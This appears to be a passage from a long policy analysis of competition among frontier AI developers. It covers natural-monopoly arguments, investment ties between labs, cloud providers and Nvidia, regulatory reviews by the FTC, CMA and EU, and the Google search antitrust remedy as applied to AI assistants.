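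Data-centre spending is much larger than any of these sums. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper hosted by Vanderbilt University, reported in March that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, mainly in data centres and their chips. By October, plans reported by Fortune came to about $740 billion for the four companies other than Oracle. Most of this money probably isn't the kind of fixed cost that creates a natural monopoly. A chip that is serving one customer can't serve another at the same moment, so the capacity for running models has to grow with use, and it costs about the same whether one developer or four use it. Only the machines for training and research belong in $F$, and their owners can later use them to serve customers.

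The need for capital can still keep newcomers out, because a newcomer has to persuade investors before it has any customers. It hasn't stopped the established labs. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026, a sum that an unknown company would find much harder to raise.

### How cheaply followers can catch up

Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that competitors don't have to match each advance at the frontier immediately. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months, and they imagine a nineteenth-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track fell that fast. Within a few years, a second company there could build a line cheaply and compete on price.

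The estimate describes the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. The frontier itself has become more expensive. Another Epoch analysis, which Goldstein and Salib cite in a footnote, found that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. One can combine the two trends to see what a follower pays. Let $F$ now stand for the cost of training today's best model. The best model of six months ago cost $2^{-6/8}$ times as much, and better methods have since reduced the cost of reproducing it by the same factor:

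$$F \times 2^{-6/8} \times 2^{-6/8} \approx 0.35\,F$$

On these trends, a developer that stays six months behind the leader pays about a third as much for training, which is still a large sum. If the leader spends $1 billion, the follower spends about $350 million, and two years later it would need to spend about $2.8 billion to stay six months behind.

DeepSeek did better than the halving rule predicts. Its V3 model came out about 21 months after GPT-4, which had cost roughly $100 million to train. Under the rule, an equally good model would by then cost about $16 million, and DeepSeek reported about a third of that for a better one. Some of the difference is surely good engineering. Followers can also save effort by training on the answers of closed models, as the makers of the open model Alpaca did in 2023.

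A rising entry cost matters less if revenue rises faster, and so far it has. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. If training costs have kept doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year, they have been shrinking relative to the market, which supports Goldstein and Salib.

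They also rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with training compute. The improvement follows a power law, so each further gain takes a much larger increase in compute. For example, if a model's error is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute makes only about 12 percent more error. This makes it hard for a rich leader to get far ahead by spending more. But a small difference in error may determine whether a model can finish a long task, and customers have been willing to pay about six times as much for closed models as for open ones.

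Goldstein and Salib, citing a November 2024 article, say open-weight models lag the frontier by about six months. The best open-weight models, which are now Chinese, were still some months behind in late 2026. Months are a slightly odd measure of a lead, though, because the same lag means a larger gap in capability when the frontier is moving faster.

### User data and training environments

The data feedback loop looks weaker than it did in 2022. Goldstein and Salib explain that developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at hard problems with easily checked answers, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. The scarce inputs are good problems, virtual environments for working on them, and well-designed rewards. User data is irrelevant "to a first approximation". Too much of it can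 do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic.

Vipra and Korinek had already thought the user-data feedback loop minor, so the two camps hardly disagree about it. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument for natural monopoly based on that loop, because a developer that depends on training environments needs fewer users. But it strengthens the argument based on fixed costs, because these environments are expensive to build and cheap to reuse.

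User data could also become important again. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's work by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. They doubt that "user data" is the right name for this, since the developer might be paying the person. But a company whose AI agents already worked inside thousands of businesses would see failures that a rival couldn't easily simulate.

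Owning private data gives a company an advantage that does not depend on attracting users to its model. Google, for example, would keep this advantage even if Gemini were unpopular. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, in a short version of Korinek and Vipra's research, notes that developers are approaching the limits of public text, which favours large technology companies with private data.

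Products also differ, and Goldstein and Salib expect this to continue. Some people find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at writing code while the other is better at mathematics, so customers may pay for both. Narechania allowed for this possibility in 2022, giving the example of two music services that recommend songs on different principles. Differentiation lets several developers keep some profit on each sale, which they need to pay for training.

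### Entry, exit and prices since 2023

When Vipra and Korinek first wrote, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent in under 18 months. Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce, but still warned that the market might tip towards a monopoly.

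They used a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. It scores models like chess players, so that a lead of $\Delta$ points gives a winning probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Based on ratings from people's votes on chatbot answers, OpenAI's best model was expected to beat Google's only about 52 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4, rated 130 points lower, only 68 percent of the time. So for ordinary requests, even a model from 18 months earlier was a tolerable substitute. But these voters don't usually set week-long engineering tasks, and customers who do have more reason to insist on the best model.

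Korinek and Vipra described prices as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. This is good for customers, but a natural monopoly can begin this way. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with two ping-pong ball factories, either of which could supply the whole world. They compete the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither earns back what its factory cost, and eventually one has to close. The lack of lasting market power that Truth on the Market points to therefore doesn't rule out a natural monopoly, which would look much like this until the weaker firms ran out of money.

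Growth rates are better evidence against tipping. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If the market were tipping towards its early leader, OpenAI should have been growing faster than Anthropic.

The evidence on entry is more mixed. Goldstein and Salib list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as the developers at the very frontier, so nobody has joined since xAI. Meta, which ranked fifth in 2024, now appears among the followers. Three smaller developers made deals with large technology companies in 2024: Inflection with Microsoft, Adept with Amazon, and Character.AI with Google. Korinek and Vipra call these deals acquisitions by proxy. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek predicted roughly this pattern of a few leaders and many followers.

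Prices at the frontier don't always fall, either. Todd noted in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic had priced Claude Mythos about five times higher than its earlier models. A larger model may cost more to run, so the price alone doesn't prove market power, but it does suggest that some customers had no cheaper model they considered good enough.

### Whether AI-assisted research widens the lead

Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that if models began to improve themselves, even incrementally, the incumbents that invested most could gain lasting advantages. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, now has some evidence on this. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data.

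METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

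At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month lag contains as much progress as 11 months used to, so a follower that stayed six months behind would fall further behind in capability. But followers can also use AI in their research, and they can buy access to the leaders' released models. The leaders' advantage is that they can use a new model before releasing it.

METR's figures don't show whether Anthropic is pulling away. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Either could be true even if the other labs have not fallen behind. If the leading labs all speed up together, they could pull ahead of the open-weight developers while still competing hard with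 each other. That would produce a lasting oligopoly instead of a monopoly.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that part of its lead is knowledge that rivals lack and could use. This counts against Goldstein and Salib's view that followers can cheaply repeat what a leader has done, since a follower can study a released model much more easily than an unpublished research method. Vipra and Korinek had listed trade secrets as a growing barrier to entry. Secrets do leak, especially when researchers change jobs, but even a year's advantage might be valuable if research keeps accelerating.

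### What a bust would do

The argument so far rests on the assumption that money stays available. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In a January essay for Brookings (2026), he had argued that Big Tech companies were trying to become "Big AI" by continuing to exclude competitors.

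American railway building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Fortune (2026) reports that it took up nearly 5 percent of GDP at its peak in the early 1870s. Investors used to think AI was safer because the big technology companies were paying for much of it out of profits. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that AI investment was becoming riskier and relied increasingly on complex, opaque financial instruments.

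Consolidation of this kind doesn't require a natural monopoly. Suppose two developers have identical costs and both lose money, but only one belongs to a company with a profitable advertising business. If investors panic, the independent developer fails first, even if its product is just as good. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that cloud companies can absorb short-term losses and are best placed to gain in the long run.

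Those companies may not be as safe as they look. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) compares a possible crash to the telecoms bust after the late 1990s and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy the assets cheaply. If these buyers rented the data centres to anyone who could pay, a bust might make it easier for new firms to enter.

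Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* is more pessimistic. It argues that earlier infrastructure busts spread benefits widely under conditions that are missing this time, though it accepts that open-weight models might serve the same purpose as cheap railway lines did. A published model remains available after its developer goes bankrupt, but someone would still have to pay for the next one.

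How long the survivors kept their power would depend on how hard it was for other developers to enter the market again. If Goldstein and Salib are right about followers, new developers could return once investors had recovered, and the damage would last a few years. If staying near the frontier requires constant research and secret methods, a team that broke up in the bust would be hard to replace.

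### Evidence that would decide between them

Falling prices can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them at this stage. Other observations would separate the two accounts better.

| What to watch | Favours natural monopoly | Favours lasting competition |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | They fall further behind on work customers pay for | They stay close at a fraction of the cost, research included |
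| Profits | Only the largest developer covers training and research from sales | Several developers do so at once |
| Frontier prices | They rise faster than running costs, and customers stay | They fall as soon as followers catch up |
| Entry | No newcomer reaches the frontier even when capital is plentiful | Another company repeats what xAI did |
| After a bust | The survivors face no serious challenge for years | New developers return when funding does |

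Profits would be the most informative evidence. If three or four developers funded their research and their next models from customer revenue for several years, without help from a parent company, it would be hard to argue that the market had room for only one. An analyst would need accounts that separate the cost of running models from the cost of developing them. Otherwise, the analyst couldn't tell whether a loss came from investment in growth or from a price war the developer can't survive.

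## Examining ties between AI labs, cloud companies and chip makers

A lab has to pay to train a model before it can earn anything from it, so it needs wealthy investors. Many of the largest have also been the lab's suppliers of computing capacity or chips, and some of those suppliers build competing models. Amazon pledged $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, according to ABI Research. Together, these two suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the round. Neither bought OpenAI, but an investor can gain influence over a lab without buying it.

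### Influence without ownership

A cloud company can pay for shares partly with its own product. Suppose it invests $4 billion in a lab, and the lab promises to spend $4 billion on the investor's cloud. If each dollar of cloud service costs 60 cents to supply, the investor spends a net $2.4 billion and holds $4 billion of shares. A pension fund would pay the full $4 billion for the same stake. The advantage shrinks when capacity is scarce, because the cloud company could have sold that computing time to another customer.

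The investor may also ask for exclusivity, so that the lab can't buy capacity from a competing cloud or sell its models there. It may take a share of the lab's revenue, and it may see the lab's finances, customer numbers or unreleased technology. Instead of buying shares, a company can also hire a start-up's leading staff and pay for a licence to its technology.

### What the FTC staff found

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the fullest public account of such terms. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent, to hand over contracts and internal documents. Its staff worked out the size of each deal from press reports and company announcements.

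| Partnership | Invested in the lab | Lab's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The Amazon row leaves out whatever Anthropic promised in return for the second half of the $8 billion. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but the documents suggest otherwise. One cloud company listed the lab's cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One also noted that it would recover its building costs even if the lab defaulted, because it could rent out the machines or use them itself.

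Some terms affected how the labs competed. At least one lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it couldn't launch a new model on its own service first. At least one investor had a right to advance notice of important decisions.

The investors also learned a lot from their partners. One saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue, and one called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into future AI infrastructure needs. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnerships as a bridge until its own model was competitive. This is close to what Khan described at Amazon's marketplace, except that the labs had expensive lawyers to negotiate the terms and got billions of dollars in return.

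Leaving a cloud partner would have been slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its systems to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. The partnerships could also hurt the cloud companies' other customers. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity. The FTC staff suggested that an investor might favour its own partner when machines are scarce, though they had no evidence from outside the five companies and did not try to measure harm to competition. They also removed company names from most of the internal material, so readers usually can't tell which of the three partnerships included a given term.

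Khan, in her last days as chair, warned in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Ferguson voted to publish the findings, but his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected to the staff's section on possible effects and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Ferguson, a Republican who became chair days later, still wanted the agency to make sure that Big Tech companies don't control AI innovators to weaken a competitive threat. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* went further, declaring that the agency had found nothing. That is true only of illegal conduct, which the staff weren't trying to establish. They did document a company planning to train its models on its partner's outputs.

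### Looser contracts and larger commitments

Microsoft and OpenAI have since rewritten their agreement at least three times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the end of full cloud exclusivity to January 2025, the month the FTC published its study. The companies removed the remaining limits in stages.

| Date | Where OpenAI could buy capacity and sell its models | Microsoft's rights |
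|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was the exclusive provider | Access to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue |
| January 2025 | Capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it | First refusal on new capacity |
| October 2025 | Capacity anywhere, but access for software developers only through Azure | A stake of about 27 percent and an exclusive licence |
| April 2026 | Any cloud, though products normally launch on Azure first | A non-exclusive licence to 2032 and a capped revenue share to 2030 |

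In the October 2025 terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). When OpenAI announced its partnership with Amazon in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI responded in a joint statement that their own relationship had not changed. Azure would still run even those requests to OpenAI models that came through Amazon, as long as the model didn't need to remember earlier requests (Microsoft, 2026). Two months later Microsoft gave up that exclusivity too (Microsoft, 2026). By then OpenAI already had deals with both Amazon's and Google's clouds (Foley, 2026).

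Some exclusivity remains. Under the February deal, Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing business agents.

Anthropic has also spread its business across several cloud companies. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that Microsoft invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025 and began offering its Claude models, which made Claude the first leading model family on all three big clouds. Anthropic's older partners, Amazon and Google, responded with larger deals. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon added $5 billion to its original $8 billion and may invest $20 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade. The investor news site Parameter reports that Google pledged up to $40 billion and holds a stake of about 14 percent, while Anthropic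 committed $200 billion to Google's cloud over five years.

The labs used to commit to spending roughly as much with their investors as those investors gave them. On these figures, Anthropic has now committed to spend about three dollars with Amazon, and about five with Google, for each dollar those companies have invested or may invest. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft is about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by the time of the FTC study. The investors' cash can't cover these commitments, so most of the money must come from the labs' customers or from other investors. The labs are now freer to choose a supplier, but they owe their suppliers much more. If a lab's sales fell short, it would have to renegotiate with companies that are its creditors, shareholders and competitors.

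The suppliers depend on the labs as well. 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, found that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its OpenAI agreements in the year to June 2026, perhaps 70 percent of its AI revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the next quarter, about 11 percent of the total. Microsoft could hurt OpenAI by cutting it off, but would also badly hurt itself.

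A newer worry is that the same companies own stakes in several competing labs. Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft has also invested in the French developer Mistral. OpenAI and Anthropic can each bargain by making their backers compete with one another, but a backer with stakes in both labs has less reason to want them to compete on price.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

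In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive to run its consumer AI division, hired most of the start-up's team and licensed its models. Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI were similar. FTC staff cited a newspaper report that Google paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, and that the founder it rehired became one of three people leading work on Gemini.

The start-up still exists as a legal entity, and its investors get paid. The buyer may avoid a merger filing because it hasn't bought the company, although it has obtained most of what made the company a competitor. If the start-up couldn't afford its next training run, it might have closed anyway, and the deal would then do little harm to competition. An authority can find out whether the start-up would probably have closed only by examining its finances and other offers, and it needs legal power over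 the deal to demand that information.

### The UK decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has unusually wide powers to review deals, because it can act once one company gains "material influence" over another's commercial policy. That may take much less than a majority of the shares. UK law also recognises a higher level, de facto control, at which the investor decides policy in practice. If an investor moves from material influence to de facto control, that counts as a new merger.

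In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because a team and its know-how amount to a business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had very few British users. The decision still set an important legal precedent, because a company can no longer assume that it will escape UK review by making a deal without buying shares.

The CMA decided that it could not review the larger partnerships as mergers. It dropped the Amazon–Anthropic case that same month because Anthropic's UK revenue was under £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. In November it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, 15 months after opening its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto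 control. The time limit for reviewing the 2019 change had long passed, so it could not review that either. Its head of mergers warned against taking the decision as a finding that the partnership was harmless to competition.

The CMA assessed the effect on competition only for Inflection, the smallest of the four. It decided that it had no jurisdiction over the other three, and those decisions did not depend on whether the partnerships helped or damaged competition. The cases therefore do not prove that the partnerships are harmless, although people sometimes cite them as proof.

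### Nvidia and Hugging Face

An outright purchase is easier for authorities to start examining, because nobody disputes that the buyer will have control. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, reports a price of about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep Hugging Face open to all models, clouds and computing platforms.

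The concern about Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is foreclosure, meaning that Nvidia could use Hugging Face to shut out rival chip makers. The deal removes no competitor to Nvidia, since Hugging Face doesn't make chips. But rival chip makers need popular models to run well on their chips soon after release, and many developers rely on Hugging Face's software to load and run those models. Nvidia could delay support for other chips, give models tuned for its own chips better placement, or use download data to see which customers were preparing to switch. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* adds a concern about pressure on customers.

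For this theory to hold, Nvidia must be able to harm rivals through the platform and must gain more from doing so than it loses. The gain could easily be larger. Suppose Nvidia earned 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of chip sales, and that favouring its own chips drove away every paying Hugging Face customer. Even if the lost revenue had been pure profit, Nvidia would break even on

$$\frac{\$150\text{ million}}{0.70} \approx \$214\text{ million}$$

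of extra chip sales. Amazon alone plans to invest about a thousand times that in 2026. A promise to stay neutral is therefore worth little if it depends only on the platform's own profits.

Nvidia's ability to do harm is less certain. Developers can copy open-weight models to another site, and anyone can adapt Hugging Face's open-source software. If Nvidia degraded the service openly, much of the community might move, and Nvidia would have wasted nearly $13 billion. Small delays and slightly worse performance on rivals' chips would be harder to notice and organize against. Nvidia also has a good reason to keep the site working well, because more open models mean more chip buyers other than Google and Amazon. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) describes the purchase as a bet on open-source AI while Nvidia's largest customers increasingly compete with it.

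The FTC used a similar theory against Nvidia in December 2021, when it sued to block the company's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also used. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Arm was much harder to replace than Hugging Face is, because a chip maker can spend years building products around Arm's designs. If the Justice Department decides the threat is real but modest, it could ask a court to make Huang's promise binding, with an outside monitor to test how well models run on other companies' chips.

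### Run:ai and the problem of small targets

Whether a US deal requires advance notice depends mainly on its value, so the agencies automatically learn of a $13 billion purchase. The EU usually reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU, or more than €100 million under an alternative test. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is below €250 million, and it could meet the lower threshold only if most of its sales were in the EU. A company that matters because millions of developers use it for free can therefore have too little revenue for the EU to review its purchase.

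The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai even though the deal was below the EU's merger thresholds. Run:ai is an Israeli company whose software divides a pool of AI chips among many jobs, and Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2024. The deal was also below Italy's thresholds, but Italian law lets the country's competition authority review some smaller deals, and the authority referred this one to the Commission. The Commission investigated whether Nvidia would make its chips work badly with competing software, or make Run:ai work badly with competing chips. It cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024, mainly because customers had alternatives and Run:ai's position in the market was small.

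Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that the Commission had no right to accept the referral. The EU's highest court had ruled in September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission can't take referrals from countries that lack the power to review the deal themselves. Italy has that power, but companies object that they can't predict when a country will use it. The EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it much harder to examine a takeover of Hugging Face or another small but important company. If Nvidia loses, the Commission can review such deals whenever a country with call-in powers asks, which is useful but somewhat haphazard.

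The UK has dealt with the problem by statute. Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to review a deal if one company has a third of a UK market and UK sales above £350 million, and the other has some connection to the UK. Nvidia could well meet those thresholds, and Hugging Face's low revenue wouldn't matter.

### Co-opted challengers or new competitors

Open Markets and AI Now read these ties as co-option, in which incumbents neutralize a threat by becoming its banker and landlord. The FTC's evidence supports them on information and on the early exclusive contracts. An investor can also have less reason to compete, even if it never gives the lab an order. Suppose a business will pay $100 a month for either Gemini or Claude, and that Google keeps $40 of this if Gemini wins. If Claude wins, suppose Google makes $15 from supplying Anthropic with cloud services, and that Anthropic earns a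 $20 profit, of which Google's 14 percent stake is worth $2.80. Google's gain from winning the customer is then

$$40 - (15 + 2.80) = \$22.20$$

instead of $40. These are invented numbers, but most of the reduction comes from the cloud contract, so forcing Google to sell its shares would remove only a little of it. The same arithmetic also counts against the fear that Google will starve Anthropic of computing capacity, because Google earns money when Anthropic does well. Labs without a powerful backer have more to fear from a shortage.

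Barnett calls early intervention "precrime" antitrust, after the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed. The term is a little unfair to merger law, since Congress wrote the Clayton Act to stop deals that "may" lessen competition, but it has some force as a warning about intervening early with AI labs. In 2019 Google had its own AI chips, a leading research laboratory and a very profitable search engine. OpenAI had nothing comparable until Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. If regulators had blocked the investment because Microsoft might one day dominate OpenAI, they might have protected Google from its most serious challenger. The exclusivity that worried the FTC staff also mostly ended without a lawsuit.

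Regulators may deserve some credit for Microsoft loosening its contract with OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while several authorities were investigating. But OpenAI's growing need for capacity, and the number of investors willing to supply it, probably mattered more. Nobody can say how far Microsoft would have loosened the contract without that scrutiny.

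Barnett's argument is more persuasive for contracts than for acquisitions. Companies can rewrite a contract within months, as Microsoft and OpenAI did, and an authority could ban a harmful term while leaving the investment in place. Once Nvidia has merged Hugging Face's staff and software with its own, a court would struggle to separate them. The FTC's late challenge to Facebook's purchase of Instagram failed partly because the market had changed. Waiting for proof is therefore much riskier with Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face than it was with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

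### Telling finance from control

A reviewer could start with what the lab may do without its investor's permission. A lender or minority shareholder commonly has a say in whether a company sells itself or takes on large debts, but doesn't normally decide where it buys computing capacity or when it releases a product. OpenAI can again choose where it buys computing capacity, but its duty to launch on Azure first still limits when it can release products.

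Voting rights are a weaker guide to a cloud company's influence over a lab. *Fortune* reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic consists of convertible notes and nonvoting shares, valued on paper at $74.2 billion in an April filing, which makes Amazon look like a passive investor. But *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an advisory newsletter from capefearadvisors, points to a credit facility in Amazon's quarterly report that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. A lab with this arrangement gets funding and computing capacity from the same company on the same schedule. A reviewer would want to know what would happen to the funding and capacity if Anthropic moved its next training run to Google.

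Prices can also help reviewers examine these deals. SoftBank, which doesn't run a major cloud, put $30 billion into the same OpenAI round as Amazon. If both paid the same price per share but only Amazon received exclusive distribution rights, a reviewer could ask what those extra rights were worth. A cloud discount far larger than other big customers get would raise the same question.

An investor needs accounts and forecasts to value its stake, but not model weights, customer lists or unpublished training methods. If its own model developers receive the weights, lists or methods, it is using the partnership to compete. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods could last until 2030. Those rights may deserve more of a reviewer's attention than Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI.

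A year after a license-and-hire deal, a reviewer can check whether the start-up still has the staff, money and computing capacity to train another competitive model.

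## Examining control of distribution

A lab that has money and computing capacity still has to reach users, often through a phone, browser or office suite that a competitor owns. AI resembles the earlier platform cases most closely in its distribution. In one of those cases, a US court has already limited how Google may distribute its Gemini assistant.

### Defaults, preinstallation and bundles

The owner of a phone's operating system can decide which assistant opens when someone holds down the home button. It can also pay or require phone makers to preinstall its own assistant. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant to companies that already use Word and Excel, and includes it in consumer office subscriptions. Google can show AI answers at the top of its search page, and Meta can put an assistant inside WhatsApp, so people come across both without installing anything new.

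People can usually download a rival, so the power of a default depends on how many do. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this for search engines in a 2025 experiment with about 2,400 Americans. Asking Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by about one percentage point. But when the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back, and a third of those paid to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. Many people had evidently underrated Bing before they used it, and a choice screen does little to correct that.

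Bundling works through price. Suppose a company would pay $25 a month per employee for an independent assistant and $20 for the one made by its office-software supplier, and that each costs $8 to supply. If the supplier sells its assistant separately at cost, the independent developer can charge up to $13 and still win the customer. If the supplier includes its assistant at no extra charge, the most the company will pay for the better product is

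$$25 - 20 = \$5$$

which is less than it costs to supply. The figures are invented, but they show how a bundle can beat a product that customers prefer. Customers may be happy with the free assistant at first. They lose out later if the independent developer leaves the market and the supplier stops improving its own product.

### The Google search case

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over how it distributed its search engine. In August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, violating Section 2 of the Sherman Act. Google handled about 90 percent of US searches and nearly 95 percent of those on phones.

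*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, by the economist Scott Morton (2026), summarizes the Google contracts that were central to the case. Google paid Apple about 36 percent of its search revenue for default placement in Apple's Safari browser and other iPhone search features. It also required makers of Android phones to preinstall Google Search and put it on the home screen. According to Mehta's opinion, Google spent $26.3 billion on these distribution deals in 2021, and about half of all US searches went through the places they covered.

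Google said that people preferred its product. Mehta agreed that it was the best search engine, but found that the contracts had denied rivals the searches they needed to improve theirs. Bing received about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it was the default, but well under 10 percent overall. Some Edge users probably like Microsoft's products more than most people do, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

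A rival could in principle have outbid Google to be the iPhone's default search engine, but if it earned less from the same searches, it would have had to give up a larger share of its revenue. Suppose Google earns $100 from a batch of iPhone searches and pays Apple $36. If a rival with fewer advertisers would earn only $40 from those searches, it would have to pay Apple 90 percent of its revenue to match Google's offer.

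Generative AI played a small part in the 2023 trial, but both sides discussed it constantly at the remedy hearings in spring 2025. Mehta wrote in his September 2025 remedy ruling that it had "changed the course of this case". AI developers had become the most credible challengers to Google Search, with far more money behind them than earlier search start-ups. Google had also begun to distribute Gemini much as it had distributed search, including by paying Samsung to preinstall it. A remedy that covered only search engines would have left Google free to use the same contracts for AI products that might replace search.

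| Part of the remedy | What it means for AI products |
|---|---|
| Ban on exclusive contracts | Google can't stop a phone maker or browser that carries Gemini from carrying a rival assistant |
| Ban on tying apps together | Google can't make access to its app store, or payment for another app, depend on placing Gemini |
| One-year limit on default contracts | Phone makers and browsers can reconsider their default every year |
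| Search-data sharing | An AI company can obtain some of Google's index and user-interaction data if it plans to compete with Google's search engine and meets security conditions |
| Payments still allowed | Google may go on buying placement for both search and Gemini |

Mehta let the payments continue because ending them would have hurt Apple, smaller browser makers and perhaps phone buyers, and because AI developers now had the money to bid. The last reason is reasonable for OpenAI, which can raise billions, but much less so for a small developer. The data-sharing order may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Microsoft Google's click data would have only a limited effect on market shares, while getting people to try Bing would have a large effect.

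The remedy does not cover Google's own search page either, where Google can show AI answers without needing a contract. Scott Morton reports that in May 2026 the company announced it was replacing its list of links with an AI experience, which will expose a huge number of people to its models.

The government had asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts, and the government had not shown a strong enough link between those contracts and Google's continued dominance to justify a break-up. A Virginia judge has since declined to break up Google's advertising-technology business, so the two federal agencies have won none of their three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

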